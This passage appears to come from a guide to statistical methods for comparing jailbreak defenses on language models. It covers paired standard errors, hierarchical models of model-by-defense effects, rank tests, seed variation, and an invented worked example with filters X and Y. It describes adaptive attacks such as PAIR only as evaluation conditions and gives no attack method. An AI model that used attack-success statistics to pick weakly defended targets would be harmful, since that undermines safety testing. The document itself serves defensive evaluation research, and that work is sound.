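Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that this gain in precision needs no new data. He recommends publishing the difference between each pair of models, with its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between the models' scores. The same format works for pairs of defenses. Miller also warns that the standard error can be too small if it ignores groups of related questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times as large as the one that ignored the groups. A safety benchmark with several rewordings of each request needs the same correction.

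Pairing also helps in planning the size of a test. If two defenses give different outcomes on 20% of requests, a test needs about 150 requests for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 620 for a 5-point difference. Many benchmarks are too small to detect a 5-point difference this reliably. Adding requests helps more than sampling more responses to the same requests. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, sampling four responses per question instead of one halves the variance, while using four times as many questions cuts it by three quarters.

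Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that strong attacks are so expensive to run that requiring large tests could shut out small academic groups and slow down research. They reply that small, inconsistent tests only shift the expense to other people, who must retrain models and rerun earlier methods on their own choice of requests. As a compromise, they propose that each benchmark include a small fixed set for quick experiments and a full set for headline claims. This could fail if reviewers come to accept results from the small set for those claims. But publishing the grid and pairing the results add almost no expense, and a group that can afford to test only two models can still make a sound claim about those two.

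### A statistical model of the whole grid

A hierarchical logistic model analyzes all the cells together. If *p* is the probability that an attack succeeds on model *m* with request *i*, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_m + \beta_i + t\,(\delta + \gamma_m)$$

where *t* is 1 with the defense and 0 without it. The log-odds of success are the sum of:

- a model term, α, which is high for models that are easy to break
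- a request term, β, which is high for requests that get through easily
- the average effect of the defense, δ, which is negative if the defense helps
- a defense-by-model term, γ, which is how far the effect on one model departs from the average

The model is "hierarchical" because it treats the γ values as draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. To compare two defenses directly, researchers set *t* to 0 for one and 1 for the other.

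A defense's success rate can depend heavily on the model. *Breaking the Assumptions*, which audited six defenses on six models, concluded that within one type of attack, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defense.

The spread τ shows whether one average is meaningful. The table shows how a defense with an average effect of −1 affects a request that succeeds half the time without it.

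| Spread (τ) | Success with the defense, on 95% of models | Models made less safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% to 35% | almost none |
| 1.0 | 5% to 72% | 16% |

With the smaller spread, the defense helps practically every model, but with the larger one it makes about one model in six easier to attack, even though the average is the same.

The method also improves the estimate for each model. If a model has few trials, its estimated effect moves toward the average of the others, so a lucky or unlucky sample distorts it less. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) found that analyzing several data sets jointly gave smaller estimation errors than averaging the results on each one. The paper's model also gives the probability that two methods are practically equivalent, which an ordinary significance test can't provide.

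Evaluators of AI systems have started to use such statistical models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version for AI evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute, and the accompanying software of the same name works with logs from the evaluation framework Inspect. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted one to 29,923 results from 54 AI models on nine agent benchmarks, with terms for how well an AI model suits a particular benchmark and a particular scaffold (the software that turns a model into an agent). These terms can change a ranking even when the AI models' average effects stay the same, just as a defense-by-model term can.

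Hierarchical models have the drawback of assuming more about the data than plain averages do, though researchers can check some of the assumptions. NIST compared models of this family with plain averages and found that well-specified ones gave similar estimates of accuracy and measured uncertainty more efficiently. A hierarchical model doesn't correct the judge's errors, so researchers still have to check the judge.

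### What five models can and cannot show

Under PAIR, AnchorRep lowered the log-odds of attack success by 0.49 on Mistral, 0.57 on Vicuna, 0.13 on Qwen-1.5 and 0.41 on Phi-3. With 100 requests per model, each figure has a standard error of about 0.3, so the four differ no more than chance would produce, and an average fall of about 0.42 describes them well. On Llama-3, however, successes fell from 50 to none, a drop of about 5.3 in log-odds even after adding 0.5 to each count.

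Five language models are enough for a hierarchical model to show that the defense helped, and that its effect was similar on four of them but different on Llama-3.

Results from five models can't show how common models like Llama-3 are, because even in a random sample, one exception in five is compatible with a true share anywhere from 4% to 62%. The spread between models, τ, is just as uncertain. With five models, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one, compared with 0.8 to 1.5 times with 20 models. A Bayesian version starts from assumptions about how large τ is likely to be, and these may influence the answer as much as the data do. Five models are also too few to explain why Llama-3 differs, because it differs from the others in many ways at once.

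Readers still want one number for an abstract or a purchasing decision, and researchers can give them one when the spread is small. When the spread is large, a short range is less misleading and takes only a few more words. For PAIR, researchers could write "AnchorRep lowered ASR by 2 to 50 points, with a median of 10." Some readers will ignore the range. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics package for AI evaluation, says people might disregard even well-calculated uncertainty when making decisions, but that reporting no uncertainty is far riskier.

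### Ranks and resampling

Simpler methods avoid some of these assumptions. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, a 2006 guide for machine learning researchers, Demšar recommended rank-based tests. To apply them to defenses, researchers treat each target model as a data set.

For two defenses, Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Researchers rank the models by the size of the difference between the defenses, ignoring its direction, then check whether one defense has most of the high ranks. A single extreme model such as Llama-3 can't dominate the result, because it gets the top rank whether its difference is 15 points or 50. But the test needs at least six models to reach the usual 5% significance level, as does simply counting how many models favor each defense.

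For more than two defenses, Demšar recommended the Friedman test, which ranks the defenses on each model and compares their average ranks. The ranks are the same whether differences are measured in points, ratios or log-odds, but they depend on which other defenses are in the test. Suppose A beats B on three of five models, giving average ranks of 1.4 and 1.6. Researchers then add two defenses that do worse than both A and B on those three models but fall between them on the other two. A's average rank becomes 2.2 and B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, although no result for A or B has changed. Comparing each pair directly avoids this problem. For such comparisons, *Should we use the post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) recommends correcting for the number of comparisons and describes Bayesian methods as better still.

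Researchers can also bootstrap the models, drawing five at random from the five they tested, with repeats allowed. For AnchorRep under PAIR, this gives a 95% interval of 6 to 34 points for the mean reduction, compared with −6 to 41 from the standard formula for a small sample. The narrower interval isn't better evidence, because no resample can include a model unlike those five. All five reductions are positive, so every resample has a positive average. Resampling models works better with 20 or more. With five, it is safer to resample only the requests and limit the claim to the models tested.

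*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with resampling whole groups of results. On a benchmark for agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to which data went into the analysis. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates.

### Training seeds in two recent papers

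If a defense involves training, the analysis should also account for variation between training seeds. Lowet and Kurzeja trained each add-on with three seeds on their main model, Qwen3.5-4B. For each seed, they averaged the improvement across several jailbreaks. They then averaged these results across seeds and widened the interval when the seeds disagreed.

The choice of seed made a large difference for the version that changes activations. Against one type of jailbreak, it lowered ASR by 12.2, 30.1 and 51.4 points across three seeds, a mean of 31.2. The margin of error on that mean is about 3 points if it covers only the choice of requests, and about 22 if it also covers the seeds. Even 22 is optimistic, because it uses the multiplier for large samples, and the one for three values would give about 49. The version that changes weights varied much less, with reductions of 54.4, 54.6 and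 56.2 points.

Lowet and Kurzeja treat the defended and undefended results as independent, although both come from the same harmful requests, so pairing them would probably narrow the intervals. They also treat the jailbreaks as independent when averaging, which may make the intervals too narrow. They trained only one seed for each of three other models and plot those results separately instead of averaging across models, which is sensible with so few models and such variable effects.

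Liu and colleagues tested three seeds for each of three sizes of their safety classifier. They measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall, but the same procedure would work for ASR. The new classifier beat the older one by 1.21, 1.76 and 0.96 points, with p-values of 0.0062, 0.0041 and 0.0050.

Running three tests makes a false positive more likely than running one, so they applied Holm's correction. It multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. All three corrected p-values are 0.0123, well below 0.05.

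The comparison's weak point is that it treats the older classifier's score as fixed. If that score varies between training runs as much as the new classifier's does, the standard errors double and the corrected p-values rise to about 0.048, so the improvement would only just pass the usual 0.05 threshold.

Retraining takes the most compute of any item on the list. One run took Liu and colleagues about 24 GPU-hours for the smallest classifier and 120 for the largest, and all nine runs took about 612. A group without that much compute could follow Lowet and Kurzeja and repeat the training on only one model. It could then estimate roughly how much the seed matters for that model, but not for the others.

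### A sample result for two invented defenses

Suppose researchers compare two filters, X and Y, that need no training. They decide in advance to use six models, 200 harmful requests and an adaptive attack tuned separately against each filter with the same amount of computing. The attack gets ten attempts per request. One judge scores every response, and people check 100 of its verdicts for each filter. The main measure is the difference in attack success rate between the filters, in percentage points, averaged across models with equal weight. The researchers also send 500 harmless requests and will call the filters similarly useful if the 95% interval for the difference in the rate of refused or garbled answers stays within 2 percentage points of zero.

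| Model | ASR, no filter | ASR with X | ASR with Y | Y minus X, in points (95% interval) | Failed answers to harmless requests (none / X / Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 41% | 52% | 11 (4 to 18) | 3% / 6% / 5% |
| 2 | 74% | 38% | 45% | 7 (0 to 14) | 4% / 7% / 7% |
| 3 | 61% | 25% | 37% | 12 (5 to 19) | 5% / 8% / 8% |
| 4 | 45% | 22% | 28% | 6 (0 to 12) | 6% / 9% / 10% |
| 5 | 30% | 12% | 21% | 9 (4 to 14) | 8% / 11% / 11% |
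| 6 | 12% | 9% | 7% | −2 (−6 to 2) | 12% / 16% / 15% |
| Mean | 50.7% | 24.5% | 31.7% | 7.2 (4.2 to 10.2) | 6.3% / 9.5% / 9.3% |

The interval for the mean allows for the fact that every model received the same requests. The difference in failed answers is 0.2 points, with an interval of −1.0 to 1.4, so the filters count as similarly useful. X also leads on the log-odds scale, by 0.34 on average. For a seventh model like these six, the difference could be anywhere from −7 to 21 points, so the researchers shouldn't promise that X will be better there. They could write this in their abstract:

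"An adaptive attack with ten attempts per request succeeded on fewer requests with X than with Y. Averaged over six equally weighted models, the difference was 7.2 percentage points (95% interval for new requests: 4.2 to 10.2). X and Y reduced usefulness by similar amounts. X had the lower ASR on five of the six models, and the highest ASR on any model was 41% with X and 52% with Y."
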